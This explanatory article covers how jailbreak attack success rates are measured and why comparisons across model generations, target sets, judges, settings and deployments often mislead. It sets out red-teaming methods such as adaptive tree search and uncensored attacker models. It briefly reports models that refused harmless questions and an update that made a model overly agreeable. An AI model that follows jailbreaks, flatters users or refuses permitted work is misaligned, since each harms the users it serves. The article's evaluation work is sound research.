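# Comparing jailbreak success rates across model generations and target sets

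## What a jailbreak success rate is and how it is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model do something it would normally refuse, such as give instructions for a weapon or write a convincing fake news story. Companies and researchers test models with these prompts and publish the results as a percentage, usually called the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack was judged to succeed.

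People cite jailbreak success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that models in general are getting safer. Whether a rate supports such a claim depends on which version of the model the evaluators attacked, what they asked it for, how many tries they allowed, how strong the attack was, and who judged the answers.

### Refusal training, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A language model learns from text that includes dangerous material, so developers train it further to refuse certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the traditional form of this training at OpenAI. It teaches the model to treat every request as either safe or unsafe, and to comply fully if the request is safe or decline if it is unsafe, for example by giving a one-line apology to someone who asks how to make a bomb.

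Whether a model refuses depends on how the request is worded. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, in the neutral language of an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full. When they asked for the same information in slightly blunter words, o3 refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe-completion training, which multiplies a score for an answer's helpfulness by a score for its safety, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way may answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest, so checking whether it refused is a cruder test of safety than it used to be.

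A jailbreak takes advantage of the gap between what a request looks like and what it asks for. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the task formally. Given a model, a harmful goal G and a judge, the attacker searches for any prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the model's response to P. The goal and the prompt are separate things here. The goal is the target behaviour, the harmful request that the model ought to refuse, and the attack method is whatever procedure turns that request into a prompt that might get through. One method can serve many goals, and many methods can serve one goal. The formula also has the judge inside it, so a different judge can turn a failed attack into a jailbreak without a word of the response changing.

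An attacker often faces more than a bare model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defences trained into the model from defences placed around it, such as filters that screen prompts and responses. "Tested system" is a safer term than "model" for the combination of the model, its settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the conversation) and any filters.

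Jailbreaking is part of red-teaming, a wider practice named after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them, so it involves more than measurement.

### One evaluation, step by step

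In a typical study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The work starts with a target set, the collection of target behaviours. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. Most sets are far smaller and fairly carefully chosen. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept only distinct requests that the major developers' latest models refused and a moderately capable model could answer. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), working for an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems. They dropped any prompt that drew fewer than two unsafe responses, ranked the rest by how many systems answered safely, and had two reviewers pick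 24 for each of 11 hazards. Because sets like this are selected for testing, a success rate on one does not measure the share of real users' harmful requests that get through.

A static attack applies a fixed transformation, such as an encoding or a role-play frame, regardless of how the tested system replies. An adaptive attack is revised in response to the replies, usually by another language model, called the attacker model. Franco ran both kinds, along with a persuasion attack that rephrases each request once without seeing any reply. The attacker models were openly available models with their refusals removed, because an attacker model that refused to attack would make the tested system look more robust than it is.

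The evaluators then send the prompts and collect the responses, and the settings they use can affect the ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple phrase-matching judges of earlier papers. Most deployed models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may be answered on the next try. Mazeika and colleagues removed that randomness by having each model always choose its most likely next word, which makes a run repeatable but hides the variation that an ordinary user would see.

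A judge labels each response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Franco used five language models from five companies as judges and counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed. The choice of judge can change which model appears weaker. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical responses to eight automated judges, and two of the judges disagreed about which of two models was weaker.

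Last, the evaluators combine the labels into a rate. For example, adaptive tree search, in which the attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, produced 667 confirmed jailbreaks in 7,826 attempts on Opus 4.8, an ASR of 8.52%.

### The same labels, two different rates

That last step looks like simple division, and it is, but there is more than one thing to divide by. Take a made-up run with 10 target behaviours and an attempt budget of three, meaning that the attacker gets three tries at each behaviour. The judge returns these labels:

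| Target behaviour | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | success | yes |
| 2 | success | failure | failure | yes |
| 3 | failure | success | failure | yes |
| 4 | failure | failure | success | yes |
| 5 to 10 | failure | failure | failure | no |

The attacker succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts, so the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 6/30, or 20%. But the attacker succeeded at least once on 4 of the 10 behaviours, so the ASR per behaviour is 4/10, or 40%. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either one as "the attack success rate".

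In symbols, let J(i, t) be 1 if the judge marks attempt t at behaviour i as a success and 0 if not, with n behaviours and K attempts at each. Then

- rate per attempt = (sum of all J(i, t)) / (n × K)
- best-of-K rate = (number of behaviours i with J(i, t) = 1 for at least one t) / n

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the best-of-K formula as a common definition of ASR and note that it yields "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". If each behaviour gets only one attempt and one response, both formulas give the one-shot rate. In the made-up run, each column of the table gives a one-shot rate of 20%.

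A company that wants to know how often a single malicious prompt gets through should use the 20% figure, or the 40% figure if it is worried about someone who will try up to three times.

A reader also cannot calculate one rate from the other. If the same six successes had all fallen on behaviours 1 and 2, the rate per attempt would still be 20%, but the best-of-3 rate would drop to 20%. If they had been spread over six different behaviours, the best-of-3 rate would be 60%. Converting between the two rates requires the individual labels, which a paper that prints only the percentage leaves out.

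Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) differ. Wan and colleagues define it as a proportion of attempts, and Maple and colleagues as a proportion of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because papers usually report the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked.

The meaning of "attempt" can change even within one study. Franco reports success per attempt for both static attacks and tree search. The static attacks applied six transformations to each of 7,826 requests, making 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, of which 80 (0.17%) succeeded. Tree search made one attempt per request, but each attempt was a whole search with many prompts. Counted by request, the static attacks succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826, or about 1%. That is still far below tree search's 8.52%,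 so the conclusion that static attacks barely work on this model holds, but the gap could be as small as about eightfold instead of fifty-fold.

A report of any ASR should also give the baseline rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils without an attack. In the table, the attack succeeded on every try for behaviour 1. If the system would have fulfilled that request anyway, the baseline rate is at least 10%, and the attack was responsible for at most three of the four successful behaviours. Maple and colleagues measure both conditions with the same requests and the same judge. Across eight systems, they found that 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one, so the second figure alone would overstate the effect of jailbreaks.

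### From examples of failure to rates

Chouldechova and colleagues recount that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings rather than percentages. Testers listed what went wrong and how they had caused it. One good example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, without a count of how many attempts were made.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks in open-ended conversations with models of three sizes and four types. After each conversation, the workers rated from 0 to 4 how well they had done at making the model misbehave. These ratings allowed comparisons between the models in the study. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. But the workers chose their own topics and graded their own success, so another laboratory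 could not have rerun the test on another model and expected a comparable score.

Automated attacks and fixed public target sets changed that. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, which became the most reused set among the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, with 510 behaviours; Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench, with 100 behaviours and a public leaderboard; and Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, with 313.

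These sets were created partly because researchers had been evaluating attacks in inconsistent ways. Mazeika and colleagues had counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated red-teaming, with too little overlap to rank the methods. Reporting an ASR did become common, and 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers in the review by Wan and colleagues do so.

### Two comparisons, and who relies on them

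People often compare jailbreak success rates across model versions to see whether a new release is harder to break. Franco pooled the two attacks that all three Anthropic models faced and found attack success rates per attempt of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of them. At face value, robustness improved and then got worse, but the attacker model had also changed before the Fable 5.1 round.

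The other comparison is between target sets, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because two papers happened to use different lists. The rate will change even if the tested systems stay the same. In the MLCommons results, the same eight systems gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and to 20.31% of plain requests for sexual content. A target set with more requests for sexual content would make all eight look worse.

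Developers use these figures most directly, to decide whether a model is ready to release and whether the last round of safety training helped. They also use the public sets. Chao and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was using JailbreakBench within two months of its first appearance. Organisations that buy or deploy a model need to know what risks it poses to their customers, and regulators need evidence they can use to hold a company to account. Maple and colleagues say that when a benchmark is used for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting, each attack and hazard it includes or leaves out needs a justification. Researchers use ASRs to show that a new attack beats the old ones or that a new defence works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these conclusions about systems and attacks rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

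## When two success rates can be compared

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful. Their answer comes from measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. They introduce their answer with the example of a medical trial.

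Suppose that 65% of the patients who took a new drug were alive three years later, against 40% of those who had the standard treatment. The survival rate was higher with the new drug, but calling that drug better is a claim about patients outside the trial. It also assumes that three-year survival is what makes a treatment better, leaving aside side effects and cost.

Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug would have an unfair advantage, because fewer people die in two years than in three. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues think that no reasonable medical study would make this mistake, but that jailbreak studies often make a similar one.

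Researchers want to compare two underlying probabilities, called estimands, which the observed rates estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, given the claim someone wants to make. Two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other fail this condition. Measurement validity means that each observed rate accurately measures its own estimand. A trial could follow both groups for three years and still lack measurement validity if the clinic lost touch with some patients on the new drug and recorded them as alive.

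### What a success rate estimates

Jailbreak research has no standard measure like three-year survival, so evaluators have to define what they want to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a threat model, written M = (s, D, C).

- s is the success criteria, a rule that gives 1 if a response really is harmful and 0 if it is not. They call it an "oracle" because evaluators generally have no direct access to it. An expert ruling on whether a response broke a written policy comes close.
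- D is the goal distribution, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about, and how likely each one is to come up.
- C is the conditions on the attacker, such as what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and whether the attacker can develop the attack on the tested system itself or only on a different model.

If the attacker gets one try at each request, the estimand is

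α = Pr[ s(L(τ(G)), G) = 1 ], with G drawn from D.

G is one harmful request (the paper writes it as P), τ is the attack's rewrite of that request within the limits of C, and L(τ(G)) is the response of the tested system L. α is the probability that the attack gets a truly harmful response to a randomly chosen request. If the attacker gets K tries, the formula must count a request as a success if any of the K responses satisfies s, which defines a different α.

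The evaluators never see α. They work with stand-ins:

| In the definition | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| success criteria s | the judge |
| goal distribution D | the target set |
| conditions C | the attack as the evaluators ran it |
| probability α | the measured ASR |

Readers can check conceptual coherence by comparing the two evaluations' left-hand columns, and measurement validity by looking across each row and judging how good the stand-in is.

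A definition can be precise and still be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this rule without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

### From "the rate fell" to "B is more robust"

Take an invented company that attacked version A of its assistant with 100 harmful requests and counted 20 successes. A year later it attacked version B and counted 12. The company announces that B is more robust. To get there from the two numbers, it needs seven premises:

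1. A and B are the same kind of system.
2. The testers asked both for the same target behaviours.
3. The testers made the same number of attempts on both.
4. The attack was equally strong against both.
5. The judge made errors at the same rates on both.
6. The difference is larger than chance would produce.
7. The rate captures what the company means by "robust".

Any of these can fail while the numbers stay at 20 and 12.

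Suppose the company tested A as a bare model and B inside its app, where a filter screens every answer. The filter could account for all eight missing successes, in which case a customer who rents B without it would be no safer than with A. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so a change in any of them can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

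Or suppose the systems match but the requests differ. Between the two tests, the company replaced ten requests for sexual content, eight of which A had fulfilled, with ten requests about weapons that both versions refuse. A would also have scored 12 on the new list. Comparisons on a fixed list can mislead too. If the developers included the 100 requests in B's training data, B may have learned to refuse those requests and little else. And if some of the requests were never harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they audited one published set, a falling rate may partly mean that B refuses more harmless requests.

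Jailbreak studies come closest to comparing two-year with three-year survival when they allow different numbers of attempts. If the testers had three tries at each request on A and only one on B, eight of A's 20 successes may have come on the second or third try. On first tries alone, A would then have scored 12, the same as B. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published case in which researchers had 392 responses per request to choose from for their own attack and only one for a rival attack, then compared the success rates of 89% and 31%.

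The same attack prompts can be stronger against one version than against the other. Suppose the testers spent weeks developing their prompts against A and then replayed them on B. The prompts would be fitted to A's weaknesses, and nobody would have searched for B's weaknesses. Maple and colleagues therefore have a rule against testing any model that helped to create the attacks. An attack can also be equally strong against two systems and still be useless for telling them apart. Kaur calculates that if an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, a failed attempt is no evidence about which kind of model was attacked.

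Judge error can also create a difference between the two rates. If B opens its answers with a warning and the judge mistakes the warning for a refusal, B may have fulfilled 20 requests, just as A did, but the judge missed eight of them. Judges can also err in the other direction. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked safe responses from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Judge error does less damage when it is the same for both systems. If the judge misses the same share of real successes on A and B, and wrongly counts the same share of failures as successes, the gap between the two rates will shrink on average, but their order will hold as long as the judge does better than guessing.

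#### Could it be luck?

The two rates alone don't show whether the difference between 20 and 12 could be chance. When both versions face the same requests, the appropriate check is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the versions differ. Suppose B refused eight requests that A had fulfilled and fulfilled none that A had refused. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each of those eight would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all eight falling the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.8%. The company would then have good evidence of a real change.

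But B could also reach 12 by refusing 14 requests that A had fulfilled and fulfilling six that A had refused. Twenty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models differ. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the result for each request to tell them apart.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals are due to a guardrail, uses this test. It also gives a Wilson interval for each rate, because the usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For zero successes in 100 attempts, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

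*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the review as finding that 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Training a model also involves luck. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way fail on different jailbreaks. If the developer had trained A again in the same way, different requests might have got through. This matters a lot if the developer wants to credit B's new training method for the improvement, but not if the claim is only that B, as released, is harder to break than A.

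#### What "robust" means

Even if the comparison is otherwise sound, the company may be mistaking broad refusal for better safety. If B refuses any prompt that involves role-play, including a request for a bedtime story, its ASR will fall, but it will also become less useful. Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Stanford AIMS Lab's *12 Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, recommends adding harmless requests to the test to detect this kind of refusal.

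A success rate also gives every success the same weight. A's 20 successes might be rude jokes and B's 12 might be working instructions for a poison. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

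A success rate also doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute eventually jailbroke every system, a success rate of 100%. But the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, an improvement that the success rate alone would not reveal. The research organisation FAR.AI therefore measures robustness in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and finds more than a hundredfold difference between them.

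#### A real case

MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, found that attacks lowered the share of safe responses by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 but by only 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as direct evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Their breakdown supports the warning. The three smaller systems in the new test had an average drop of about 21 points, close to the old figure, and several large systems with small or negative drops pulled the overall average down.

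### When a comparison survives a failed premise

A strict reader could use these premises to reject many published comparisons. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), came close to doing so when it concluded that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later position paper is more permissive. It presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient, so a comparison that meets both is sound. It also calls comparable estimands necessary, which rules out directly comparing two rates that measure different things, although such rates may still imply something about a pair of estimands that do match.

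The Stanford chapter sets even stricter conditions for a valid comparison: the same way of counting attempts, the same distribution of goals, the same definition of success, and a judge with equal error rates on both sides. That is a good standard for designing a new test, but it is too strict for deciding whether existing results mean anything, because a comparison with a known flaw can still support its conclusion if the flaw biases the result against that conclusion.

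Suppose the invented company had allowed one try at each request on A and ten on B, and B still had the lower success rate, at 12% against 20%. Extra tries can add successes but never remove them. If the first of the ten tries was the same as the single try on A, then B's one-shot rate on those requests is at most 12%, and B did better than A. This conclusion compares one-shot rates for both models, so the estimands match even though the rates were measured with different numbers of tries. The company cannot say how much better B did. With ten tries on A and one on B, the extra tries would favour the company's conclusion, and the result would be very weak evidence for it.

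The same reasoning applies to the rise in ASR that Franco found from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which followed a change of attacker model. A stronger attacker may explain the rise, but if the new attacker was weaker, the rise is even stronger evidence that Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak.

Sometimes evaluators can also work out how large a bias could be. After collecting their results, Maple and colleagues noticed that one of their 11 attacks had used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, although Qwen was also one of the eight models under test. This broke their own rule and may have made Qwen look worse than it is. Let R be the success rate against Qwen over all 11 attacks, as a fraction. In the worst case, that attack succeeded every time, and leaving it out would lower the rate by (1 − R)/10, to (11R − 1)/10. A rate of 30%, for example, could fall no further than 23%. Maple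 and colleagues calculated that even the largest possible correction would not change Qwen's grade, so they kept both the model and the attack.

Their limit does not fully account for bias, because they also tuned the attack settings on three models, including Qwen, and the formula corrects for only one attack. Still, they know which way both biases are likely to run, and a reader who wants to argue that Qwen is more robust than its grade suggests could start with these biases.

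#### Looking for a single failure

Some red-teaming doesn't need comparable success rates. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. This shows that DeepSeek had left a known vulnerability unfixed, whatever the success rates on the two models were. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their argument, calling it an "existence proof".

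Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a single reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by 20. A test that finds no failure barely lowers those odds, because a model that rarely fails will usually pass.

A perfect score is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. A model that complies with one request in a thousand would get through 520 independent requests without a failure about 59% of the time, so a perfect score on a test of that size is weak evidence of safety. But Kaur also thinks critics have gone too far in dismissing benchmarks. A model that complies with one request in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on 299 independent requests. A test of ordinary size can therefore support a claim about safety when the failures in question are common.

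#### Why MLCommons still reports ASR

Maple and colleagues report ASR even though they accept most of the case against it. They grant that randomness in the attack, the model and the judge can shift the rate, and that a result for one version of an attack may not represent the others, as *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues. They keep the measure because it is widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work.

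Success rates are worth publishing because they are familiar and clear. Comparison with earlier work is a weaker reason, since Maple and colleagues warn readers against comparing their rates with those in their own previous release. The rates are more useful within a single release, where every system faces the same requests with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues also grade each system against a fixed reference system, which removes some of the error that the judge makes on all systems alike. They acknowledge that the judge's error may also vary by system or attack, and this grading does not remove that variation.

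## What counts as the same model

The invented company's first premise was that versions A and B are the same kind of system. To check this, a reader has to know what the testers attacked, and a model's name leaves out much of that information.

Here, a model version means one exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at one numerical precision. It is only one part of a tested system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list the components that a public model name usually covers: the weights, system prompts, document retrieval, misuse classifiers, generation settings, hardware and serving software. A provider can change any of these without changing the name.

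Evaluators identify models in several ways, and some pin down much more than others:

| What the evaluator names | Example | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-4o | everything, including the weights |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | filters, hardware and serving software; outsiders must trust the provider about the weights |
| Set of weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, downloaded | system prompt, settings, filters |
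| Compressed copy on a host | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | system prompt, settings, filters, and whatever the host changes |
| Deployed system | Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's app on a given day | very little, if the evaluator recorded every part |

Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) = s to mean that the name i, used in context c (a date, a country, a type of account), refers to system configuration s. A name is stable if it refers to the same s in every context where someone wants to rely on the result, so a name that is stable enough for a week of testing may not be stable enough for a comparison across a year.

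### Same name, different system, and the reverse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. A model's behavior can also change under the same name without any change to its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

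Two names can also belong to one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards on topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of these for the vetted users of Mythos. Plotting the two as separate models would count the same weights twice.

One name can cover two models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer any request that Fable's classifiers flag as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. On those topics, a comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 may partly compare Opus 4.8 with itself.

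Compressed copies cause similar confusion. Hosts often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. The Qwen model that both wrote attacks and took part in the MLCommons test appeared under two names because the host served a copy rounded to 8 bits. In the next release, Maple and colleagues plan to match models by their weights instead of by the host's name for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that rounding might also affect safety. A jailbreak success rate measured on the rounded copy is therefore only an approximate guide to the original model's rate.

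### The effect of an ordinary system prompt

Changing the system prompt can affect jailbreak success rates even if the prompt wasn't written with safety in mind. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with three attack methods. They prepared attack prompts for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with each model in its default state. Then they sent the same attack prompts to the model in that state and in five others, where the system prompt described a personality, such as a conscientious or an anxious one. The models always chose the most likely next word, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

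Without an attack, no model fulfilled any of the requests in any state. With an attack, the personality described in the system prompt sometimes changed the success rate greatly. The LAA attack succeeded on 2% of the requests against Meta's Llama-2-7B in its default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The AutoDAN attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person. No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious prompt that raised LAA's rate against Llama-2-7B left AutoDAN's rate against the same model at 16%.

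Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher rate than the default. If the six states differed only by chance, the count would still be about 17 or 18, because the default would have the highest rate in only about one pair in six. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence than this count. When Park and colleagues repeated the LAA test on all 520 AdvBench requests, the rate for Llama-2-7B still rose from 1.5% to 53.9%.

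They also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online for everyday use. These are some of the success rates for LAA:

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

The smaller model looks more robust in the default state, but the larger one looks more robust under 13 of the 15 role prompts. A company that chose the smaller model because of its default jailbreak rate and then deployed it as a data analyst would have chosen the less robust one, at least against this attack.

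Small changes of wording matter too. On Llama-2-13B, the original description of an agreeable person lowered LAA's success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Park and colleagues found that the model's internal activity just before it answered predicted whether an attack would succeed, and that this activity shifted with the system prompt. They do not claim to show that the shift causes the change in success rate.

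These are small models, and the Llama-2 pair dates from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current models. The effect also depends on the target set. On two other sets, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any state. The success rate also has little room to rise where an attack nearly always works. For example, LAA's rate against the Vicuna model stayed between 94% and 98%.

### Settings and access routes

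#### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z. The temperature T controls how the model turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Park and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the LAA attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B in its default state from 2% to 20%, while the PAIR attack showed no clear trend. Published success rates for LAA, AutoDAN and PAIR are hard to compare because the original papers tested them at temperatures of 1, 0.7 and 0, respectively.

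Temperature also affects how reliable a single run is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 prompts and found that the share on which it switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

Even temperature 0 doesn't make a run fully repeatable. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests changes the order of its arithmetic. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when a run was repeated at temperature 0. But only 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped, and the flips mostly cancelled out. Still, a gap of a percentage point or two between two versions may be no larger than the gap between two runs of one version.

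#### Reasoning effort and response length

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off. If users have that choice, Anthropic averages its safety results with reasoning on and off. If they don't, it reports only the results with reasoning on. Fable 5.1 always reasons first, so its rate covers only that setting. If reasoning affects how well a model spots harmful requests, some of the difference between Fable 5.1's rate and an averaged rate will come from the difference in settings.

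The limit on response length, which changed the ASR in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, can cut an answer off before the harmful part or before a late refusal. Models also differ in how much they write without a limit. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, three months apart, whether various numbers were prime. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. A similar change on harmful requests would leave a judge far less harmful content to find, whether or not the model's willingness to help had changed.

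#### API, app or download

People reach the same model through an app, through an API (the interface that developers use to build their own products) or, if the developer publishes the weights, by downloading it. Anthropic's app adds a long system prompt with safety instructions. The API adds none unless the developer writes one. Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, by both routes, and these are the shares that drew a harmful response:

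| Model | API, no system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 through the API and better in the app, and both differences are larger than the margins of error. So in this comparison, whether the new model is safer than the last one depends on where it is used, and a developer can't infer from either result what will happen under their own system prompt.

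Someone who downloads a model controls all of this. They can write any system prompt, choose the temperature and leave out the filters.

### The bare model or the whole deployment

Evaluators can test a model alone or with the protections its users would encounter. A developer that wants to know whether its safety training worked should test the model alone, since a filter would hide the training's failures. The same goes for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers needs to test the model with the bank's own system prompt and filters in place.

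The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of one product. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model, with its safeguards on, had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful cybersecurity requests, whether sent plainly or with 30 public jailbreak techniques. In the later system card, Fable 5 gave harmful responses to about 3% of plain requests through the API, with the production safeguards off and a much wider range of topics. Comparing the two results directly would wrongly suggest that jailbreaks make Fable 5 safer.

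Even a test of "the whole system" may leave parts out. Anthropic ran some of its launch tests with Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, but for ordinary users, Opus 4.8 answers those requests. The tests therefore measure how well the classifiers stop Fable, but not how Opus would have responded. Monitoring is even harder to include. If a company reviews suspicious conversations and closes accounts, an attacker who needs 500 tries may lose access after 20, but a tester with the company's permission will get all 500.

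A low jailbreak success rate for a whole system is also no reason to ignore the model inside it. Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than bare models, but they expect the most resistant systems to be built on more resistant models. Their first full release covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't test this.

### Models that change or disappear

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found the later one less willing to answer sensitive questions. OpenAI offered the two as separate dated snapshots, so researchers could examine the change, but a researcher who had recorded only "GPT-4" could not have said which version produced a result.

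*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts collected from online communities on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The prompts worked about equally well on the March and June snapshots, but on the November snapshot about 71% of them had success rates below 10%. The November snapshot also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers put them inside the failed prompts. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. If so, part of the improvement came from recognising known attacks, and a new attack might not have been blocked as often.

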